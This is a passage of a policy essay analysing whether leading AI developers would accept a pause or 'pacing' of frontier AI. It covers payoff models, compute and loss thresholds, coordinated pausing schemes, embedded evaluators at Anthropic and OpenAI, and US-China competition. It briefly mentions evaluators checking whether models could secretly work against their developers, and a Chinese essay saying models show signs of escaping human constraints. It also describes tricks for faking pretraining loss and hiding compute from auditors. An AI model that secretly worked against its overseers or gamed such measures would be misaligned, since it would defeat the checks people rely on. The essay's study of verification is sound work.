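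Mowshowitz offers some evidence that model quality matters a great deal. He considered Anthropic's 45% revenue growth in the third quarter disappointing, and blamed a period when its models compared poorly with competitors'. A freeze would prevent further changes in relative model quality, whether they would help or hurt Anthropic. He also reads the filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of Anthropic's business plan, and as claiming that the company would lose to its rivals without it. A halt would interrupt that plan, but also the plans of its domestic rivals.

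Anthropic's spending gives it a stronger reason to dislike a long halt. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) listed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030, an average of about $108 billion a year, compared with its current run-rate revenue of $81 billion. The company could pay for a six-month halt out of its cash, but if revenue stayed flat for years, the commitments would be very hard to meet unless suppliers renegotiated.

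The rankings don't clearly support the charge either. Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI in September, but Amodei's first essay came out during the difficult period Mowshowitz describes, when OpenAI's Astra was impressing users. A freeze that month would have left Anthropic with the larger business and arguably the weaker model. By late November, the two companies had the same model score on Parekh's scoreboard, and their revenues were closer than in the summer. In the leader and follower example, firms this evenly matched rarely disagree about a freeze.

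Musk and Hassabis, both followers, supported Amodei's direction in September. This is some evidence that slowing down doesn't mainly protect the leader, since followers would probably object if it did. But they may have thought a slower leader would be easier to catch, and they endorsed pacing, not a freeze.

The charge is therefore more convincing about compliance costs than about a halt. Sacks spoke up mainly for companies much smaller than the leading labs, which are the companies fixed costs would hurt. A leading developer may sincerely fear the technology and still prefer the version of a safety rule that suits its business, so the details of its proposals are better evidence than its motives.

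### Starting dates, thresholds and exemptions

In the example, being ahead when the freeze begins is worth 20, the difference between 60 and 40. If the government announced the date in advance, each firm would have reason to spend up to 20 more to secure the lead by that day. The announcement could cause the rush that the freeze was meant to prevent. An immediate order avoids this, but it hurts a company that has paid for most of a training run and does not yet have a finished model. That company will ask to finish the run first, and a rival that has just released its own model will object.

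Thresholds decide which companies a rule covers. The bill that Anthropic circulated in October sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOPs (the arithmetic operations used to train a model). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported that Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable if limited to "true frontier companies", but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he compared the threshold with roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs for leading models, a hundred times as many. Safety advocates have a reason to want a low threshold, as VandeHei and Allen note, because people can download and customize smaller models that have few guardrails.

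A high compute threshold for audits spares small companies and burdens the leaders little, but a high threshold for a halt threatens the leaders. If the government stopped only training runs above 10²⁷ FLOPs, every developer below that threshold could keep improving until it had nearly caught up. A halt at 10²⁵ would freeze the followers as well and preserve the leaders' advantage. A leader that wanted to entrench itself would therefore ask for the low threshold for both audits and halts, and the followers would resist it.

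A limit on capability works like a halt with a high threshold, in that the leader reaches it first. VandeHei and Allen reported that OpenAI's founders Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something of this kind on November 30. Developers would share limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and each would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next limit. The others could catch up while the leader did this. That makes it an odd proposal from a leading company that only wants to stay ahead, though OpenAI may expect to pass such tests sooner than its rivals.

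Exemptions can just as easily make an equal rule unequal in effect. If companies may still release models they finished before the order, the one with the strongest unreleased model gains most. This could matter a lot, because many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models are too dangerous to release, according to VandeHei and Allen. An exemption for adapting existing models to particular customers favors companies that already have many customers. An exemption for military work favors companies with defense contracts, and one for small developers could tempt a large company to fund research at a small one.

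Each exemption turns some opponents of a freeze into supporters but gives the companies that don't get it a new reason to object. Letting the companies settle these details among themselves would favor the largest. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) warned that a safety collaboration could hide an anticompetitive alliance, and proposed a supervised process in which civil society also helps develop the standards.

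## How would a developer know that its rivals had stopped?

A company that will stop only if its rivals stop needs a way to check whether they have, but the check does not have to be perfect. In the assurance version of the two-firm example, Northgate stops once it is more than two-thirds sure that Calloway has stopped. Suppose Northgate is 60% sure, and then an inspector who catches half of all cheats visits Calloway and finds nothing. That raises Northgate's confidence to 75%, so it stops. If the inspector catches only one cheat in five, a clean report raises Northgate's confidence to just 65%, and Northgate keeps racing.

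The inspector also has to know what counts as stopping, so the companies need to settle that first.

### A pause that begins with a failed test

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed in 2023 that developers tie their pauses to tests of particular models. Suppose Northgate has just trained a new one. The scheme would work like this:

1. An evaluator tests the model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon. The model fails.
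2. Northgate stops training and fine-tuning it. It also stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to similar ones already on the market, and holds back related research papers.
3. Calloway receives notice of the failure, from Northgate or from a third party, and pauses work on its own similar models.
4. Northgate isolates the model, guards it against theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer. Calloway improves its own safeguards where necessary.
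5. Both resume when they reach agreed safety thresholds. These might be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause, so a model might have to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed.

Unlike a general moratorium, the scheme stops nothing until a model fails a test. That makes it easier for companies to accept, but also gives them a reason to train models to pass the tests without making the models safe. Alaga and Schuett suggest keeping the test questions private to make this harder.

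They leave open which models count as "similar", mentioning architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible criteria. This is a serious gap for a company trying to check on its rivals. Calloway could insist that its model works differently from Northgate's, and Northgate would have no good way to dispute this because it has never seen inside Calloway's model.

### Who checks, and who ends the pause

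Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who is in charge.

| Version | How rivals learn of a failed test | Who checks that developers pause | Who decides when they resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers publish test results | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | The developer whose model failed tells them | The other developers, backed by contractual penalties | The developers together |
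| Shared auditor | The auditor tells them | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | The regulator tells them | The regulator, which can impose fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Public pressure needs no contract or new law, but it gives Northgate almost no information about Calloway. A pausing agreement adds penalties, though a company could decide to pay the penalty and carry on. It also makes competitors inspect one another. In a survey of 51 experts, cited by Alaga and Schuett, scrutiny of one lab by another was among the least popular ideas, though 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

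A shared auditor avoids this problem, because Calloway can let the auditor inspect its systems without showing them to Northgate. Alaga and Schuett thought this version came close to the best balance between what would be good for society and what companies might accept, and hoped it would raise fewer problems under competition law. They thought governments should eventually require pauses by law, which would bring the highest compliance but take longer to arrange.

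Whoever is in charge will face pressure over when a pause starts and ends. A leading company might trigger one dishonestly to hold back its competitors, and a company that is behind might trigger one to catch up. Once a pause begins, companies whose own models have not failed will probably want to resume before the company whose model did. If each decides for itself, the first to resume gives the others a reason to follow. If they decide together, a company that benefits from the pause can try to prolong it. An outside adjudicator looks much better on both counts, if the companies choose it before they know whose model will fail.

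### A stopped training run and a busy laboratory

Suppose Northgate uses half its research computers for one large training run and half for small experiments with new algorithms. In March it stops the run, tells Calloway, and moves the run's computers to the experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of such research, in which

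software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Labor here includes work done by AI. If Northgate's labor stays the same and the computing power available for experiments doubles, progress becomes about 37% faster (2^0.45 ≈ 1.37). Northgate has stopped its largest project but is finding better algorithms faster than before. If those algorithms halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability, a run of the original size will achieve as much after the halt as one twice as large would have before it.

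Northgate has still given up the model that the run would have produced, and small experiments can mislead. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical method that makes small runs only 1.1 times as efficient but very large ones 4 times as efficient. A company limited to small runs might discard it. Davidson expects such effects to slow progress only slightly, given how he thinks companies measure it, but a long ban on large runs could make them more important.

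Whether Northgate has stopped depends on which definition the companies have adopted. It would have met the request in the 2023 open letter, which covered only the largest training runs. Alaga and Schuett would have developers stop publishing related research. They are less certain about stopping the research itself, but they warn that work on algorithms during a pause could cause a sudden jump in capabilities afterward. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) counts experiments to improve algorithms as capabilities work, so by its definition Northgate has not stopped.

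In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) observe that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity. They prefer a narrower rule so that companies can keep using their computers for safety research and to serve customers. In doubtful cases, they would rather restrict harmless work than exempt work that speeds up AI.

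Calloway would be unwise to treat Northgate's announcement as a full stop. It might still accept the arrangement if it could run experiments too, but the company with better researchers or more computers would then make more progress during the halt. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that another developer could also steal the methods that a company in Northgate's position was saving for later. They would still support a limit on training alone if nothing better were available, because even a temporary delay gives people more time to prepare.

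### Why training compute is a poor measure

The number of arithmetic operations used to train a model is a poor guide to how capable the model will be, although it is attractive to limit because large runs need many chips. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, attributes much of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

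That is less than a tenth of the 10²⁷ that David Sacks had called typical of leading models. A halt on runs above 10²⁶ would still have let Anthropic train most of its 2026 models. McCandlish gave this as a reason for regulators to set the threshold at 10²⁵ and also consider capabilities and the speed of research. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

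In a LessWrong comment (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026), the user backslashN called the figures bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's strongest models having used more.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed measuring pretraining loss instead, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of p, its loss on that word is −ln p, so a lower average loss means better predictions. Loss can also be expressed as perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Under his plan, developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could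 understand and monitor their models well enough.

Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member of the evaluator METR who preferred loss to compute as a measure because more efficient use of computing power seems to explain so much of the recent acceleration in AI research.

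Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, but noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. A company that had reached the limit on loss could therefore still improve its models through reinforcement learning. It could also fake a poor loss. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model gives any word containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, however capable it is. An auditor would easily spot that trick, but there are probably subtler ones.

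A company checking on a rival would want several measures, including how much computing power the rival uses for research. OpenAI measured model loss on its own code, so companies would need a common set of test data to compare results. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could create such a set fairly easily.

### What a company can see and what it can hide

A developer can know only roughly what a rival spends. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. From that figure, OpenAI could tell how large Anthropic's operation is, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

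Product releases are easy to see, but they come too long after training to show promptly that a rival has stopped. A company can also use a model internally without releasing it.

Dean and Larsen want companies to record what all their computers are doing. Each entry would show who ran a job, on which chips and for how long. Entries for research jobs would also include the code and data. The company would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In one of their illustrations, capabilities research normally takes 66% of a company's computing power, but 20% under a pacing rule.

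A company could defeat this by renting computers elsewhere or by labeling capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not reliably verify a slowdown, but they argue that stronger auditing would limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means a company could hide 6% of its computing power, it could still make substantial progress. In Tadepalli's formula, cutting research's share of compute from 66% to 6% while keeping the same labor reduces progress only to about a third of its normal speed, which is a lot when rivals have stopped completely. A secret project would have fewer people, so the real figure would probably be lower.

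A rival's employees could reveal that it had not stopped. A large training run involves many people, any of whom might talk to an auditor or a regulator, which is why Alaga and Schuett recommend whistleblower programs. This safeguard may weaken as AI systems take over more of the research and fewer employees need to know about any one project.

### The embedded evaluators of late 2026

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, and compared them with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behavior in AI, also wants them. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, although some of the worst risks arise while a company is still using it internally.

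Anthropic was the first of the two leading companies to let independent evaluators work inside it. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six evaluators received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to redact some sensitive information.

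That exception mattered a great deal in the first report. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and saw internal data on training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say how far they depended on the redacted evidence.

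On September 12, Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, described a narrower program with four organizations.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with a further test of its monitoring planned |
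| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff accept no payment and have six weeks with a handful of models. OpenAI decides whether they may see more. OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

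Apollo's terms are a little more generous. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes further conditions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding because it is unfavorable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

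### Could the evaluators confirm a halt?

OpenAI's outside evaluators, such as METR and Transluce, probably could not confirm that the company had stopped. Their task is to assess how models behave and how well the company's safeguards work. METR could describe the training run it has been asked to examine, but that would not show that OpenAI had no other run in progress. A secret run would also produce the kind of internal model that Transluce is not allowed to write about.

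METR is in a better position at Anthropic, because it has seen data on training compute and has tried to measure how fast the company is progressing. It could more easily confirm that a large training run had stopped than that progress had slowed. METR estimated that the rate of improvement had doubled, but would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one, so it could easily miss a modest slowdown.

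Redaction might be less of an obstacle than the November report suggests. Anthropic treats details of its computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and a rival would need some of them to judge for itself whether Anthropic had stopped. But a rival that trusted METR would only need METR to tell it whether Anthropic had stopped. METR could report that Anthropic had started no training run above an agreed size since March, without revealing anything about how the company trains its models.

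For such a statement to be reliable, METR would need access to all of Anthropic's computing records, including those for rented machines, and would have to keep checking for as long as the halt lasted. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans that would partly meet these requirements by letting evaluators monitor how the company allocates computing power, how much of its research is done by AI, and how well it oversees its AI agents. METR would also need methods that work against a company determined to deceive it. After its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

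METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it the closest thing to the shared auditor that Alaga and Schuett had in mind. In 2023 they thought only ARC Evals, since renamed METR, could fill that role. But METR negotiated its access to assess each company's risks. To act as a shared auditor, it would need both companies' permission to tell each whether the other had stopped, and similar access at Google, Meta and xAI.

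## How do foreign rivals change the calculation?

The American government can order every developer in the United States to stop, but not a company in China. A halt that would appeal to developers if all their rivals were domestic may appeal less if a foreign rival can use the time to catch up. How much less depends on how likely the foreign company is to overtake them and how much they would lose if it did.

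### A third company that keeps going

Suppose Northgate and Calloway have a foreign competitor, Meridian, that is not subject to American law. Meridian is behind both firms and stays behind as long as at least one of them races. If both stop, Meridian overtakes them with probability f, and being overtaken lowers each firm's payoff by 2. Stopping together is now worth 3 − 2f to each firm on average, while racing together is still worth 2.

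| Chance that Meridian overtakes (f) | Each firm's payoff if both obey | Each firm's payoff if a court strikes down the order | Expected penalty needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

When f is above one half, both firms would rather race than stop together, so both gain if a court strikes down the whole order. Without Meridian, a successful challenge left Northgate worse off. With Meridian in the race, Northgate and Calloway both have reason to sue and can share lawyers. If Meridian were certain to overtake them, each would get 1 by obeying, which is what Northgate gets when it alone has to stop. Northgate would then gain nothing from the order also binding Calloway.

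Cheating also becomes more tempting. If Northgate races secretly while Calloway stops, it stays ahead of Meridian and gets 4, rather than the 3 − 2f it gets by obeying. To deter cheating, the expected penalty has to exceed 1 + 2f. With a fine of 5 and an f of 50%, the government would have to catch more than 40% of cheats, up from 20% without Meridian. Northgate's managers could also tell themselves and their staff that they were cheating for their country's sake. But if the secret project were too small to keep Northgate ahead of Meridian, cheating would gain it only 1, as before.

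A modest foreign threat can also undermine trust between the domestic firms. In the assurance version, where racing alone brings 2.5, Northgate would stop without the threat of a penalty if it were confident that Calloway would stop too, but only while f is below 25%. Between 25% and 50%, both firms still prefer a joint stop to a joint race, but each would rather race whatever the other does, which turns the assurance problem into a prisoner's dilemma.

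The loss of 2 is as arbitrary as the other payoffs. If each firm lost 5 by being overtaken, they would prefer racing together once f passed 20%. If each lost less than 1, they would prefer the halt even if Meridian were certain to overtake them.

### How far behind are Chinese developers?

*中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), by the Chinese commentator Wang Zhiyuan, collects several measurements, including one from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. It uses ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and Dola-Seed-2.0, from the Chinese company ByteDance, scored 1,464. Under this chess-style rating system, a 39-point gap means voters would prefer Claude's answer about 55% of the time. Wang also expresses the gap as 2.7%, but that percentage means little, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would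 shrink it without changing how often each model wins.

In September, seven or eight of the top 20 models on the site's leaderboard were Chinese, though American models held the first six places. Usage had shifted further towards Chinese models. In September 2025, American models handled 76% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. A year later, Chinese models were processing 61.2 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a week there, about three times as many as American models.

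These figures probably understate the gap that matters for a halt. People voting on short answers cannot tell which model would be better at months of AI research, and developers may choose a model because it is cheap. The leaderboard also leaves out models that companies use only in-house.

The gap in computing power seems to be wider. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* describes democracies as having a substantial lead, which it attributes partly to American export controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, since it competes with Chinese open-weight models. And if most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as it says, a Chinese company with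 good algorithms may be able to do a lot with fewer chips.

Chinese developers may also learn directly from American models through distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. According to Wang, three American institutions accused six Chinese companies of this on September 8. Chhabra testified that since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve any company that is majority-owned from China, wherever that company operates. Published research helps Chinese developers too, although Americans can also study the papers and model weights that Chinese companies release.

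### What six or twelve months would do

How much China would gain on the United States during a halt depends on which of these sources Chinese progress relies on. Suppose the best Chinese developer can do today what the American leaders could do six months ago. The table shows how the two countries would compare at the end of a halt that stopped all American progress.

| Assumption about Chinese progress | After a 6-month halt | After a 12-month halt |
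|---|---|---|
| It continues at its present pace | Level | China 6 months ahead |
| Half of it comes from copying American models | Level | China 3 months ahead |
| All of it comes from copying American models | Level | Level |
| New chip controls halve China's research computing power | US about 1.6 months ahead | China about 2.8 months ahead |

Chinese developers who depend on copying American models could keep catching up during a halt, because those models would stay on sale. They would run out of better models to copy only once they had drawn level. If the United States wanted to protect its lead during a short halt, it would have to stop Chinese companies from using its existing models, which is hard because anyone can open an account through an intermediary.

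Chip controls would slow China from the start, but by a smaller percentage than the share of computing power they remove. The last row uses Tadepalli's formula from the previous section, in which halving a company's research computing power slows its progress by about 27%. To halve China's pace, the controls would have to remove about 79% of its research computing power. Export controls cannot do that within a few months, because they do not take away chips that Chinese companies already have. A halt could also make it easier for those companies to get chips, because chipmakers and data center owners that had lost American training work would look for other customers.

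The size of the lead is uncertain. Suppose the government thinks it is between three and twelve months, with every value equally likely, and expects China to keep its present pace. A six-month halt would then give China a one-in-three chance of overtaking. In the three-firm example, Northgate and Calloway would still prefer the halt to racing, though the penalty for cheating would have to rise from 1 to about 1.67. They would break even with a halt of seven and a half months. With a twelve-month halt, China would be certain to catch up, and both firms would want a court to strike the order down.

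A Chinese lead might not last if the order stopped only large training runs, because American companies could keep improving their algorithms in small experiments and move ahead again soon after the order ended. That makes a narrow halt less likely to put American companies behind foreign rivals for long, but it also lets more of the dangerous research continue. And if a Chinese company automated its research during the halt, the Americans might never catch up.

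### Should an American halt wait for China?

The Trump administration does not want the United States to lose its edge over China, according to ABC News. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to set up an alert system for AI incidents, but *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At the two leaders' third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen on November 19, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But concern about China did not stop his administration from taking Anthropic's best public model off the market for nineteen days in June.

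Amodei also wants to stay ahead of China, but he thinks the United States can slow down and still do so. In his September essay, he acknowledged that pacing has to deal with "important geopolitical dilemmas". In November, he said his answer was to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". In the three-firm example, the controls make f smaller, so American companies can slow down for longer.

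Amodei has proposed several agreements with China, which ABC News lists from most to least feasible. Governments could ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. They could agree to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. Or they could set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep its deterrent. The comparison is weakest on verification, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

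Mowshowitz agrees that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that the United States has other ways to restrain China. He supports three chip-control bills that Amodei endorsed. On the assumptions above, he and Amodei are right about a slowdown that sets progress back by less than about seven months, but their argument does not extend to a halt of a year or more.

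Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported on December 7 that Amodei would support a full pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. A week earlier he had called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". The two statements are compatible if he thinks nobody can arrange such a freeze at present, but in that case he has conceded very little. A domestic order that also bound OpenAI, Google and Meta would not meet his condition, although Anthropic might still obey it.

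Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, thinks Amodei has not shown why a Chinese lead would be so harmful. In *The Race to What?* (2026), he accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. He doubts that a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

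This is a disagreement about the size of the loss, which was 2 in the example. The American government could also reduce the loss for its own companies, even if China's progress continued unchanged, by keeping Chinese models out of the American market during the halt. The ozone treaty similarly restricted trade with countries that didn't join. A ban on AI models would be much harder to enforce, because anyone can download an open-weight model, but large American businesses would probably obey it. The ban would not address the military worry.

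### What Chinese officials and scholars say

Beijing reacted badly to Amodei's proposal to combine talks with export controls. His September essay had asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centers. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as calling the plan "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Technology policy commentator Xiang Ligang noted that Amodei wants to slow China down and widen the American lead, even though he accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

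Two months later, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a worried essay titled *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). In it, 青原 (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. 青原 concluded that no country can control such risks alone.

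Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. It weakens the argument that Chinese leaders would never consider restraint because they see no danger. But the essay does not propose a halt, and it blames "individual countries" for damaging trust through repeated export controls and exclusive clubs. It says this has held back cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. The controls that give the United States time to slow down may therefore also make China less willing to join in.

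A follow-up on the journal's website, 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), calls for safety red lines that nobody may cross and for AI that always remains under human control. It also calls for reasonable room for industry to experiment, and stresses that each country may choose its own way of regulating. Because full consensus is out of reach for now, it proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. An agreement to stop frontier training would come very late in that sequence, if at all.

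Chinese scholars differ on how much international cooperation to expect. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, in *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* (2026), described 2026 as the year global AI governance moved from forming a consensus to building institutions. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) is much more skeptical. It interprets Anthropic's June proposal as requiring both the United States and China to take part, and lists reasons that would be hard to arrange. Companies can train models secretly in private data centers, and outsiders can hardly detect a better algorithm. AI would go through several generations while diplomats negotiated. Thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups would remain outside the agreement, though few of them could afford the largest training runs.

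Fudan University also notes that the US Defense Department agreed with eight technology firms in May 2026 to put their AI on its classified networks. A Chinese negotiator would have as much trouble checking what American companies do for the military as an American would have checking on China, though American writers usually worry about the second problem. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI would not solve this, because Beijing would have little reason to trust inspectors chosen by American companies.

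A country that is behind has another reason to hesitate, since a freeze would keep it behind. In the 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, pacing between unequal firms works when the leader slows down and lets the other catch up. American policy aims to keep China from catching up. China might be more willing to accept a halt once it had caught up, but by then the United States would have lost the lead that, according to Amodei, makes slowing down feasible.

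### What governments have agreed to

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risk, but neither has agreed to slow down. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which describe the dialogue as an exchange of "views on risks and benefits". The American text refers to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text calls it AI.

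The incident channel seems designed for accidents and misunderstandings. Wang connects it to an episode that CNN reported on September 18. In the spring, American military analysts had received a report from an AI system that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. The military was preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst realized the report was wrong. Chinese and American officials met in New York two days after CNN's story, although neither government has publicly linked the two events.

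US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that he expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly about serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

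The Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天 had asked for something firmer in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It called for the November talks to define what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and to settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to report. Such a system could eventually support a joint halt. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a pause spreads when one developer tells the others that its model has failed a test. Governments could pass on the same news, but they would still need to agree on how to respond.

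The Shenzhen meeting on November 19 produced a little more. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the leaders also agreed that military decisions using AI should always involve humans. That is the most specific promise so far, but it covers military use and would let both countries train models as fast as they like.

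In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China, to seek a wider agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The compact is so far only a proposal, and Trump had rejected global rules eleven days before the announcement, so he may be unwilling to sign anything binding. Disclosure and independent checks would still help prepare for a halt, because without them no country can confirm that another has stopped.

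### Moving the work abroad

An American halt could also fail to stop American companies if they moved the restricted work to another country. For Northgate, moving would be much like cheating, except that it would pay the cost of the move instead of a penalty. If the order did not apply abroad and Calloway stayed, Northgate would gain by moving whenever that cost was less than 1 + 2f. Fear of foreign competition would tempt it to move as well as to cheat.

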